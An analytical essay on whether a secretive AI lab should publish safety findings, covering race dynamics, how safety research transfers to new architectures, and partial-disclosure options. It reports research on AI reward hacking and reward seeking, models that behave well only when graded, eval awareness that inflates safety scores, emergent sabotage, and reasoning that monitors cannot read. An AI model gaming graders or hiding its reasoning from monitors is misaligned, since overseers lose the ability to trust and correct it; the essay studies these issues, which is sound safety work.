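Competitors could find other hints in public. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published on the day of the release, described o1 as a specialised extension of asking a model to "think step by step", a trick researchers had published in 2022. Members of the o1 team later discussed backtracking and the benefits of longer thinking in Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*. But OpenAI's earlier paper on grading every step suggested a technique that DeepSeek tried and dropped.

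DeepSeek's own earlier work probably mattered most. Its researchers had published the group-comparison algorithm in early 2024, months before o1-preview came out. Guo and colleagues credit Junxiao Song, one of those researchers, with proposing the algorithm and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics. DeepSeek may also have learned a little from OpenAI's products. The web pages it used to train R1's underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not include them on purpose.

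The 69 days therefore show how close DeepSeek already was, and are much weaker evidence of how fast a rival could copy a method from scratch. SSI's competitors may not already have an equivalent of DeepSeek's algorithm.

A commenter on *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* (2024) pointed to press reports that OpenAI had invented the method, under the name Q*, in the summer of 2023. Counting from then, DeepSeek was almost a year and a half behind. If those reports are right, OpenAI had the method to itself for about 14 months before it released o1-preview and for only about two months afterward. A safety paper would have shortened OpenAI's lead much more in 2023 than in October 2024, when competitors were already trying to match the model.

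However careful the first lab is, its secret lasts only until somebody else finds the method and publishes it. Once DeepSeek had published its methods, OpenAI could not control how others used them. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* explained that DeepSeek's licence let anyone train new models on R1's answers. Gibney (2025) reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that by September 2025 other researchers were using the published methods to improve existing models and trying to extend the methods beyond mathematics and programming.

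### The gap between leaders and followers

Several groups have estimated how far other labs lag behind the leaders. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. It has also compared Chinese and American models. An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones. The blogger yaroslavvb used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

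| Comparison | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind American, since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight behind closed, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
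| Best open-weight models in mid-2026 | About 2 to 3.5 months | yaroslavvb |

The estimates differ on the gap's trend as well as its size. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, while yaroslavvb found that it had shrunk a lot since late 2024. The private benchmarks are probably a better guide than the public ones, because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on public questions.

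These figures all measure the time between public releases. They leave out the time a leading lab spends using a model before releasing it, which for o1's method may have been more than a year. They also measure performance, and a lab can fall behind because it lacks computing power even when it knows exactly what its competitors are doing.

Still, a new method can close a gap suddenly. yaroslavvb found the widest gap on record, 9.8 months, for DeepSeek's V3 model in December 2024. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, which it had built on V3's underlying network, and *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap at around that time. The two analyses used different tests, so the change may look sharper than it was. But SSI could not safely assume that a competitor ten months behind on ordinary benchmarks would need ten months to catch up once it had the right idea.

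AI may also be shortening the time between a hint and its use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In 2008, Flake took 13 days of occasional reading to guess most of Kaminsky's flaw. However, working out a flaw from its repair is much easier than working out a learning method from a safety paper.

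### Departures, leaks and independent discovery

Competitors can also learn about a method by hiring someone who knows it. Even a recruit who brought no documents and kept every promise of confidentiality would remember which approaches had failed.

SSI has already lost its co-founder Gross to a competitor, Meta. Sutskever told Patel that he had refused Meta's offer to buy SSI and that Gross was the only person from SSI to join Meta. Gross presumably knew at least the outline of the research as it stood in mid-2025, but there is no public evidence that Meta learned anything from him.

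Leaks are often less useful to competitors than they sound. The press reported the name Q* about ten months before o1-preview came out, yet no competitor released a comparable model first. The reports gave the name and a rough idea, but readers had little way of knowing whether the idea worked.

Sutskever seems to expect independent discovery. He thought several very powerful AI systems would most likely appear at roughly the same time, and that companies would probably end up with similar technical approaches. In past advances, he said, one company moved first and the others "scrambled" to produce something similar. He also guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. If SSI withheld its safety findings until then to protect a lead of perhaps a few months, outsiders could lose years of preparation.

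### What a release or a silence gives away

A lab cannot release a new kind of system and keep the system's existence secret. Sutskever said that a release makes clear that "something different is possible", which fits what happened after o1-preview. Before a release, competitors must consider that an approach may never work. Afterwards, they can spend much more on the search because they know a working approach exists.

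For this reason a lab may prefer to announce nothing. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models firms in a race with several stages, where nobody knows how likely success is. A firm that completes the first stage may announce it for an immediate benefit, but the announcement also helps its opponent. In the model, firms share this success only if it comes soon after the race begins. A likely reason is that an opponent who has searched long without success is becoming pessimistic, and an announcement would make it more hopeful.

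But outsiders can also learn something when researchers stop publishing. American physicists began concealing their results on nuclear fission around 1940 (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*). In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, looked through foreign journals for responses to his work. He found that papers on fission had stopped appearing and that the leading American researchers in the field were no longer publishing. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. His conclusion was correct, though it is hard to say how much difference his letter made, because Soviet spies had also reported on British and American work.

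Flyorov could draw that inference because the physicists had published before. Suppose a lab normally publishes something about continual learning in four months out of five. The chance of three silent months in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%, if the lab has discovered nothing, and 100% if it is hiding a discovery. After three such months, a competitor that had put the chance of a discovery at 5% should raise it to 87%, provided nothing else could explain the silence. If the lab had never published anything, three more silent months would be equally likely with or without a discovery, so the competitor should stay at 5%.

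SSI publishes little, so competitors can learn almost nothing from its silence on any one subject. MIRI's policy of keeping results private by default had the same advantage. If a lab publishes freely until it finds something dangerous, competitors can infer from the sudden silence that it has found something. Such a lab would do better to start delaying all its papers by a fixed period long before it has anything to hide.

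### What rivals do when they learn they are behind

Learning that another lab is ahead might make a developer give up, or rush and neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity, so at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

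If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team. It chooses *s* = lead/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a team that leads by 0.3 accepts a 70% chance of disaster, while one that leads by 1 or more takes no risk at all. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
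|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know their own capability, because they can't tell whether taking risks would change the result. Real labs can hardly avoid knowing their own capability, so the other two columns matter more. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if its opponent is weak too. Any close race is dangerous when teams know everyone's capability. At high enmity, the race is therefore safer if teams don't know one another's capability, but this can reverse when enmity and *μ* are both low, as in the bottom row.

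Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of this model but added luck. In their version, two states race, and a state with performance *k*₁ beats one with performance *k*₂ with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the earlier model.

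When luck can affect the race, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge, even between bitter enemies. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6. If small leads rarely decide the race, states gain little by cutting corners against a close opponent, and states that learn they are far apart compete less.

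Which model fits better depends on how predictable the research is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low when developers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when they are improving a familiar technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the uncertainty had fallen enough for the American government to forecast when it would have a bomb and spend accordingly. A lab with an untested new method is in a position closer to that of 1940, so telling competitors roughly how far along it is may do little harm. Once everyone knows that more computing power reliably improves results, the same information becomes more dangerous.

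The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss also suggest that boasting without evidence is a bad idea. In 1957 Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check the claim, believed it was far behind and rapidly built more missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, and many other things influenced the Cold War, so the cases are a weak test of the model.

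*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some direct evidence about people. In the experiment, paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff but raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

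The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between 60% and 90%. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind took more risks than those ahead. The effect of an opponent's choice was fairly robust. The effect of being ahead was weaker, and was statistically significant in one version of the regression but not in another. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas a careless AI lab may endanger everyone.

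These studies concern what competitors know about one another's progress, not what they know about how a method works. Rumours and investors' announcements about SSI give competitors information only about its progress. They suggest that SSI may be ahead, but competitors can't check how far. Khrushchev's claims left the Americans in roughly the same position. A published safety finding would also suggest that SSI had made progress, but it would at least help a hurried competitor make its own system safer.

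## How far research on today's systems applies to a different one

If SSI keeps its safety findings private, outside researchers will go on studying language models that stop learning at release. If their results don't also hold for SSI's system, the public loses a great deal from the secrecy rather than a little. The loss therefore depends on transfer, the extent to which a safety result found on one kind of system holds on another.

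Outsiders can't measure how well safety research transfers to a method they have never seen, but they can consider how closely that method is likely to be related to current ones. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) arranges the discoveries behind language models as an evolutionary tree, from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning and the transformer to the reasoning models of 2024. The post argues that human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. It is mainly about how soon a new paradigm might arrive, but the tree is also a rough guide to which safety tools would transfer. A tool that needs only a network with many layers should still work if something replaces the transformer. A tool that needs the model to write out its reasoning depends on the newest branch, reasoning models,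 so a fairly small change could make it useless.

### Tools for looking inside a network

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested whether three interpretability tools built for transformers also work on recurrent networks. A transformer looks back over all the earlier words in a text, while a recurrent network carries forward a compressed summary, called its state, and updates it with each new word. They used two recent recurrent designs, RWKV and the state-space model Mamba.

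The first tool, steering, changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity. Researchers record the activity *h* when the model picks answers that show some behaviour and when it picks answers that don't, then subtract the averages:

*v* = mean(*h* with the behaviour) − mean(*h* without it).

Adding a multiple of *v* while the model runs should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it should make it less likely. The team tried seven behaviours, including refusal and a wish to survive. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. It hardly changed flattery in either model. RWKV generally responded less than the transformer Llama 2, but more steadily. Adjusting the compressed state also worked, but combining this with ordinary steering was only slightly better than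 ordinary steering alone. The team had hoped that the state would make recurrent networks easier to steer.

The tuned lens extracts a model's best prediction of the next word from partway through the network. It requires each layer to add a correction to the previous layer's output, as layers in the recurrent networks also do. In these networks, the predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lens mostly returned the words the model had just received, because Mamba uses the same table of numbers to encode input words and to produce output words.

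The most useful result for safety came from probes, simple formulas that estimate from a network's activity whether an answer is true. Paulo and his colleagues trained versions of Mamba to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. They fitted probes to easy questions that mentioned Alice, then applied them to hard questions that mentioned Bob. The probes still separated right answers from wrong ones, scoring above 70% on a scale where guessing scores 50%, even though the model was giving the wrong answers. Probes fitted without labelled answers did worse, as they did in the transformer.

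These results suggest that a new architecture alone does little to prevent research from carrying over. But Mamba and RWKV differ from transformers only in architecture, which is one of the four parts of a learning method. They learn from the same sort of text, with the same objective and much the same update rule. Diffusion language models, which refine many words at once instead of writing one after another, would be a harder test of the tuned lens because there is no single next word to predict.

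In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) changed the objective and the data as well. Their agents learned through reward to find food and survive in a simulated world, with no human text to imitate. Using methods from neuroscience, the team found that the agents remembered patches of food and planned ahead. The methods also worked on other recurrent architectures. The agents are far simpler than anything SSI would want to sell, but methods that scientists developed to study animals may be more likely to work on an unfamiliar system than methods developed for one kind of network.

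### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, were a smaller change of method, and safety researchers have had two years to see how it affected their work. The change let them read a model's written reasoning, while older models that answered at once had given them much less to read. When OpenAI announced o1, it wrote that this reasoning might let developers "read the mind" of the model, provided that the reasoning was faithful and legible. OpenAI added in the announcement, which *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* quotes, that developers must not train the reasoning itself to look compliant.

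The change also revived an old failure. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent in a boat-racing game that exploited a badly chosen score instead of racing as intended. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), recalls that such worries went out of fashion after ChatGPT, because a language model asked to help make paperclips responds much as a helpful person would. Then developers began training models by reinforcement on programming tasks, some of which had faulty tests, and the models learned to cheat. The boat-racing example was therefore relevant to language models too.

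But the new failure differs somewhat from the old one. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking, in which a system scores well by doing something its designers didn't intend, from reward seeking, in which it works out what would score well and acts on that. The boat hacked its reward without having any concept of reward. A reward seeker may behave perfectly while it expects a grader to catch misbehavior, then misbehave when it thinks nobody is checking. The 2016 finding was a good warning of cheating, but the obvious remedy, a better score, would not by itself fix a model that behaves well only for the grader.

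Open reasoning models then let outsiders study how such traits develop. The developers of Olmo 3 published checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* used them to find out when the model starts remarking that it is being tested, a habit that inflates safety scores. The remarks appeared about 1% of the time during pre-training. They became much more common when the model learned to imitate example answers, nearly disappeared when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled their frequency. Outsiders could not have done this study with o1 because OpenAI kept its checkpoints and raw reasoning private.

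Olmo 3 also shows how a convenient substitute can mislead. In July 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* examined four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, taught each checkpoint that its grader wanted one thing and that some other authority, such as its users, wanted another. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Two days later, however, Meinke wrote that models were now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

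Both findings may be correct. OpenAI may have trained o3 for longer or on more varied tasks, or the smaller replication may have missed a weak effect. Either way, an outsider who could study only Olmo 3 would have had little reason to worry about reward seeking in o3, even though both are language models trained with reinforcement learning.

A reproduction of Anthropic's work had a similar outcome. Anthropic had found that a model that learned to cheat on the company's own programming tasks also misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Black and colleagues (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute on open models. They followed Anthropic's procedure where the company had published the details, and replaced its private programming problems with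 public ones. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, their models cheated consistently. The wider misbehaviour was reproduced less well, as the "(Some)" in their title suggests. The unpublished details may explain the difference, but outsiders can't easily check.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Research on monitoring written reasoning would be the first affected if models stopped writing their reasoning out. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. OpenAI said this was unintentional and that the model was not thinking in a hidden layer. The company also disputed a report by The Information that a new technique had made the model's thoughts less transparent. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected models' thoughts to keep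 getting harder to monitor.

If SSI's systems reason entirely in internal activity, a monitor that reads text will have nothing to read. A truth probe could still examine that activity, and Paulo and colleagues' results give some hope that it would find something. However, a probe measures only what its designers chose to measure. Someone reading a refund assistant's written reasoning might notice a plan to please customers by promising them free shipping, even though nobody had thought to look for one. A probe for whether the assistant believes its own answers would probably miss the plan, because the assistant might believe everything it tells customers.

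Tests that need only a system's answers would transfer best. The refund lab's 400 morning requests would work equally well whether the assistant reasons in English, in numbers or not at all.

### Safety tests on a system that keeps learning

Such a test would still work under continual learning, but its result would apply only until the system next learned. If the refund assistant passes all 400 requests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.75% of similar requests. That figure stays valid until the developers change the model if the weights are fixed, but only for a day if the assistant learns every night.

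Testing more copies also takes more requests. If 1,000 shops each have an assistant that learns separately, a full morning test of them all takes 400,000 requests. The lab could test 20 shops chosen at random, but if 5% of the shops had developed a fault, it would miss the fault 36% of the time.

Capability tests have the same weakness. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a continual learner might not understand something during a test and then figure it out later. A lab that tested such a system's knowledge of hacking would find out what the system knew at the time, but not how quickly it could learn the rest, which matters more.

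Byrnes also doubts that weaker AI systems could supervise a continual learner, as some researchers hope they can supervise language models. Suppose a system has spent six months developing a strategy for a new company. Even a supervisor that checks only one decision in a thousand can't judge that decision without knowing what the system has learned, so checking a few decisions takes nearly as much work as redoing the project. If the supervisor does learn all of it, its own aims may shift as it learns.

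Interpretability tools would also need maintenance, since an update even a day later may move the pattern a probe was fitted to detect. A summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* lists continual learning among the unsolved obstacles to relying on interpretability alone.

Researchers who study language models often ask whether a model that behaved well in training will also behave well in unfamiliar situations. This worry might matter less for a system that learns continuously. Byrnes argues that most situations are unfamiliar to such a system only once, because the reward corrects it as soon as it has acted. The exceptions are actions it can't take back and options it deliberately avoids trying, as a person might avoid an addictive drug. But correction helps only if the reward is right, and the refund assistant's nightly corrections make it worse.

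More optimistically, Patel told Sutskever that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and that he saw no reason why very advanced AI should be different. The comparison is weaker for a continual learner, because it might relearn a fixed fault from its users, whereas Linux doesn't learn from its users.

Outsiders can work on these problems without waiting for SSI. *My research agenda and work* argues that an AI capable of taking control would most likely be a language model to which developers have added continuous learning and better control over its own thinking. Researchers can already add crude versions of both to open models. If the forecast is right, much of the current work on language models will remain relevant, though researchers will have to repeat many of the measurements as the system changes.

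### Laws of training

A theory might transfer further than any particular tool, if it describes what learning does to behaviour in general. Several groups have recently tried to develop one for reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, an update changes the share of answers that show a trait by

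Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean(*w*).

*z* is 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The update multiplies each answer's probability by *w*, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when *z* and *w* tend to rise together.

Suppose 10% of the refund assistant's answers flatter the customer, and each update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and leaves the others at 1. The covariance between flattery and the multiplier is 0.018 and the mean multiplier is 1.02, so the share of flattering answers rises by 0.018/1.02, or about 1.8 percentage points, to 11.8%. After twelve such updates it reaches about half. This can happen even if the lab never rewarded flattery, because flattery may be common in answers that earn thanks for other reasons.

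*Trait Hitchhiking* demonstrates this in a toy system where the reward depends only on an answer's hidden quality. A trait that tended to appear in good answers became more common, one that tended to appear in poor answers became less common, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait that no answer showed could not change. That last result offers limited reassurance, because the toy system stores the probability of each answer separately, whereas in a neural network, training on one behaviour can produce another. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* cites an earlier experiment in which models that had learned only to write insecure code began saying that humans should be enslaved.

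Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it on several models and training procedures. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which enough variety in training could make reward seeking win, however unlikely it was at the start.

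The prediction might explain why o3 became a reward seeker and Olmo 3 did not, though nobody has yet shown that it does. It would also be useful to a lab like SSI, which aims to build a system that can learn any job. But such calculations assume that researchers can recognise a trait and count how often it appears, and that training reinforces some behaviours at the expense of others. The nightly update that counts thanks as success meets the second assumption. A system that learned only by predicting the next part of each document it read would have no reward to seek, so a theory of reward seeking would explain little about it.

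Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies how the traits a model has before reinforcement learning affect the result, including cases where common traits become more common. A new pre-training method would therefore change the outcome even if the reinforcement learning stage stayed the same.

Some regularities seem to hold across many current systems. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in the weight changes of 13 language models trained with 10 reinforcement learning algorithms. The pattern was regular enough to predict the final weights from an early part of training, which made training up to 2.5 times faster. This is good evidence that theory can transfer between algorithms, and the speedup shows that a theory of training can immediately help capabilities.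 Because all 13 systems were language models, the paper gives no direct evidence about other kinds of systems.

### The case that outsiders are studying the wrong system

Byrnes has made the fullest argument that work on language models will miss the dangerous kind of AI. He expects a different paradigm that learns the way the human brain does, and thinks its safety problems will resemble those of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned games by trial and error, more than a chatbot's.

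Byrnes's argument starts from where a system gets its abilities. In pre-training, a language model learns to write what a person wrote in the same situation. He illustrates how much this contributes with made-up odds of a model producing a difficult proof: 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pre-training, 1% after human feedback and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. By those numbers, imitation multiplies the odds by 10⁴⁷ and all later training multiplies them by only 300. Through imitation the model also picks up human habits and a good deal of human decency, and later training mostly selects among behaviours it already has.

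Byrnes argues that people don't learn that way. Someone who watches Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but joins the queue only if they want some. They may copy a person they admire, but they do so because they want to. A brain-like AI would likewise learn facts from watching people without adopting their values, and its wants would come from its reward. Unless its developers found a way to write a reward that made it value kindness for its own sake, it would be kind only when that helped it get something else it wanted. Researchers could therefore learn almost nothing about it from the friendliness of today's chatbots.

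Remedies might transfer even less well than observations. In human-feedback training, developers usually keep a model close to what it learned by imitation, because a model that moves too far from it produces nonsense. Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would have to learn nearly everything from reward, so the same restraint would stop it from becoming capable. His argument resembles Sutskever's remark that a system's ability to learn values and its ability to act on them may both depend on how it generalises.

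A commenter named Ryan, replying to *Foom & Doom 1*, gave reasons to expect more overlap between today's systems and a new one. He argued that a new method will probably be weak at first, and that developers will combine it with language models because the combination will work better sooner. Nearly any method can mix imitation with reinforcement, he argued, and a brain-like system would probably benefit from a large amount of good human data even though people manage without it. He also expected progress to be gradual, based on his estimate that the Go program AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computation to get from skilled human play to far beyond the best human.

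Byrnes replied that reflexive imitation would hinder a mind that is trying to understand things. He also thinks that once a brain-like system does anything language models can't, superintelligence may be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. A company with 50 researchers could do 30 person-years of research in about seven months. Another commenter pointed out that evolution must have built the brain from many small steps, each useful by itself, which suggests a more gradual path. Someone else answered that a steam engine copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place.

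One part of Byrnes's forecast already looks doubtful. In 2025 he expected language models to remain ordinary productivity aids and never to work as independent researchers. A year later, one of Prime Intellect's agents beat the human record in the company's version of the NanoGPT contest, although it could build on other people's submissions. That weakens his claim about how far language models can go, but it doesn't show that a brain-like system would behave as well as they do. If SSI's model is a language model that changes its weights as it reads, as the unnamed experts quoted by Globes think, it is more similar to current systems than anything Byrnes describes.

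Even if Ryan is right that a weaker version will come first, outsiders can study it only if someone shows it to them, and a secretive lab might go through all the intermediate stages in private. Byrnes expects that if word of a brain-like method gets out, others will build it too fast for anyone to prepare. If it stays secret, he thinks the public can't assess its risks and outsiders can do little safety research. The only deliberate slowdown he finds plausible requires excellent secrecy and a group far enough ahead to use its lead for testing, and he thinks it would gain months at best. So someone who agrees with him that outsiders are studying the wrong systems may still conclude that a lab should not publish a brain-like method.

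### Choosing a public stand-in

Outsiders could prepare by studying a public system that resembles the secret one in some important way. The right system to study depends on which part of the method they think is new.

| Public stand-in | What it could share with the unknown method | What it probably lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba or RWKV | An architecture other than the transformer | A new objective or update rule |
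| An open language model retrained every night | Weights that change in use | Whatever makes the secret method learn well |
| Agents trained only by reward, as in the foraging game | Goals that come from reward, not imitation | Language and general ability |
| The human brain | Fast, reliable learning from little data | Editable code and copies that can pool what they learn |

Byrnes favours the brain as a stand-in because scientists can study it now, before anyone has built a machine like it. Sutskever also uses the brain as evidence. He told Patel about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever suggested that emotions act as a value function, and that the human version is remarkably robust apart from a few problems such as addiction. A safety researcher could study what makes it robust, and why it fails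 in addiction, without knowing anything about SSI's code. But Byrnes says there are dozens of competing theories of how the cortex works, so the brain is poorly understood too.

The open language model is the most practical choice. A university team could build its own refund assistant, retrain it every night on the day's conversations and see whether it stopped asking a manager. If the habit disappeared under several different update rules, SSI's system would be worth checking for the same fault. The team would learn much less if the habit survived, because the secret update rule might still destroy it. The o3 and Olmo 3 results show that a negative finding should give little reassurance.

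Testing several stand-ins gives useful but limited evidence about the secret method. If a pattern has held in all *n* cases so far, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that it will hold in the next one as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A fault found in all five of five stand-ins would therefore have a 6 in 7 chance, or 86%, of appearing in a sixth system of the same sort. A lab keeps its method secret because it differs from published ones, so the true chance could be much lower. Five stand-ins that differ in architecture, objective, data and update rule would give better evidence about the method than fifty transformers.

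Outsiders could also use each stand-in to predict how SSI's system will behave, and record the predictions before SSI releases anything. They might predict from one stand-in that the system will answer the same request differently after a month of use, and from another that it will learn a prohibition from three examples. Anyone with ordinary access to the product could check both. A stand-in that led to wrong predictions about visible behaviour would be a poor guide to hidden faults, though correct predictions might still be right for the wrong reasons.

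SSI could settle the question much sooner by telling researchers whether their stand-in was close enough to be useful. Even a yes or no would reveal something about the method, and how much depends on how specific the stand-in is. In the invented search through 64 directions, a yes would reveal one bit if the stand-in resembled half of them and all six bits if it resembled only one.

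## Publishing safety findings with the method left out

A lab that won't publish its learning method can still publish much of what it has learned about safety, because the useful part of a finding often reveals little about the method. For example, the lab can warn a shop that its refund assistant may stop asking a manager, without telling rivals much about how the nightly update works. A company as private as SSI is far more likely to agree to this than to publish everything.

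Critics can object that nobody can check a claim without the evidence for it, and that a lab choosing what to leave out can omit whatever embarrasses it. Suppose the lab has found 20 faults in its assistant, fixed 15 and published reports on only those 15. Every report is true, but readers will think the lab fixes everything it finds. The lab could correct that impression by also announcing that it is withholding reports on five unrepaired faults, and saying roughly how serious those faults are. Knowing how many reports were withheld would give a rival almost no information about how the assistant learns.

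### What a lab can publish instead

The lab could leave out the training recipe and report only that its assistant had started skipping the question. Other developers could then look for the same fault, and shops could limit refunds. To avoid hinting that the assistant learns after release, the lab could write "after long use" instead of "after three weeks", but readers wouldn't know how soon to check.

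Readers would have to trust that the failure happened as described. The number of trials would help them judge the report, and publishing it would reveal nothing about the method. If the assistant skipped the question 80 times in 400, the true rate is probably between 16% and 24%. If it skipped the question 2 times in 10, the true rate could be from about 3% to 56%.

Reproducing the failure in a small public model would be more useful. The lab could build and release a stand-in like the university team's, using a published update rule that counts thanks as success. Researchers call a model deliberately given a known fault a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies of biology. Outsiders could look inside it, try remedies and confirm that the fault was real, but not that the secret system fails for the same reason. A remedy that worked on the public model might therefore do nothing for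 the original. The lab could try each remedy on both systems and publish only whether it worked. Rivals would learn that the lab considers nightly updates worth studying, which Conjecture would have counted as a leak. The lab could make that clue vaguer by building several model organisms with different update rules.

The lab could also release some of its 400 morning requests for other developers to use, since they reveal little about the method. It should keep the rest hidden, because a test becomes less reliable once developers train on it. If an assistant passes 99% of 200 published requests but only 80% of 200 similar hidden ones, its developers have probably trained it on the published ones. Outsiders cannot check the lab's own scores until it releases its system.

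A general theory requires the least trust, because mathematicians can check a proof without believing anything else the lab tells them. But they can't check whether the theorem applies to the secret system. The refund lab's theorem covers systems that learn only from their users' approval. If the lab confirms that its assistant is one of these, it reveals the assistant's objective. If it refuses to comment, developers of other approval-trained systems can still use the theorem, but outsiders don't learn whether the lab's own assistant is at risk.

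The lab could also publish everything after a delay. Outsiders could eventually repeat the whole study, but until then they would have nothing to examine and would have to trust the lab not to withhold an urgent warning. Cryptography offers a partial check. A hash function turns any document into a short string of characters, and in practice nobody can find a second document that gives the same string. The lab could publish the string for its finished paper today and the paper itself in two years. Anyone could then run the function on the paper and confirm that the lab had not changed or removed anything. The string can't force the lab to publish, but if the lab also announces a publication date, outsiders will know if it misses the date.

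### What Apollo and OpenAI published about o3

Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI combined several of these forms in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the study in which later checkpoints of o3 sided more with their grader. They changed what the model believed about the grader, because observing its behavior alone was not enough. When the grader rewards the right thing, a model that seeks a high score behaves identically to one that tries to do what its developers intend.

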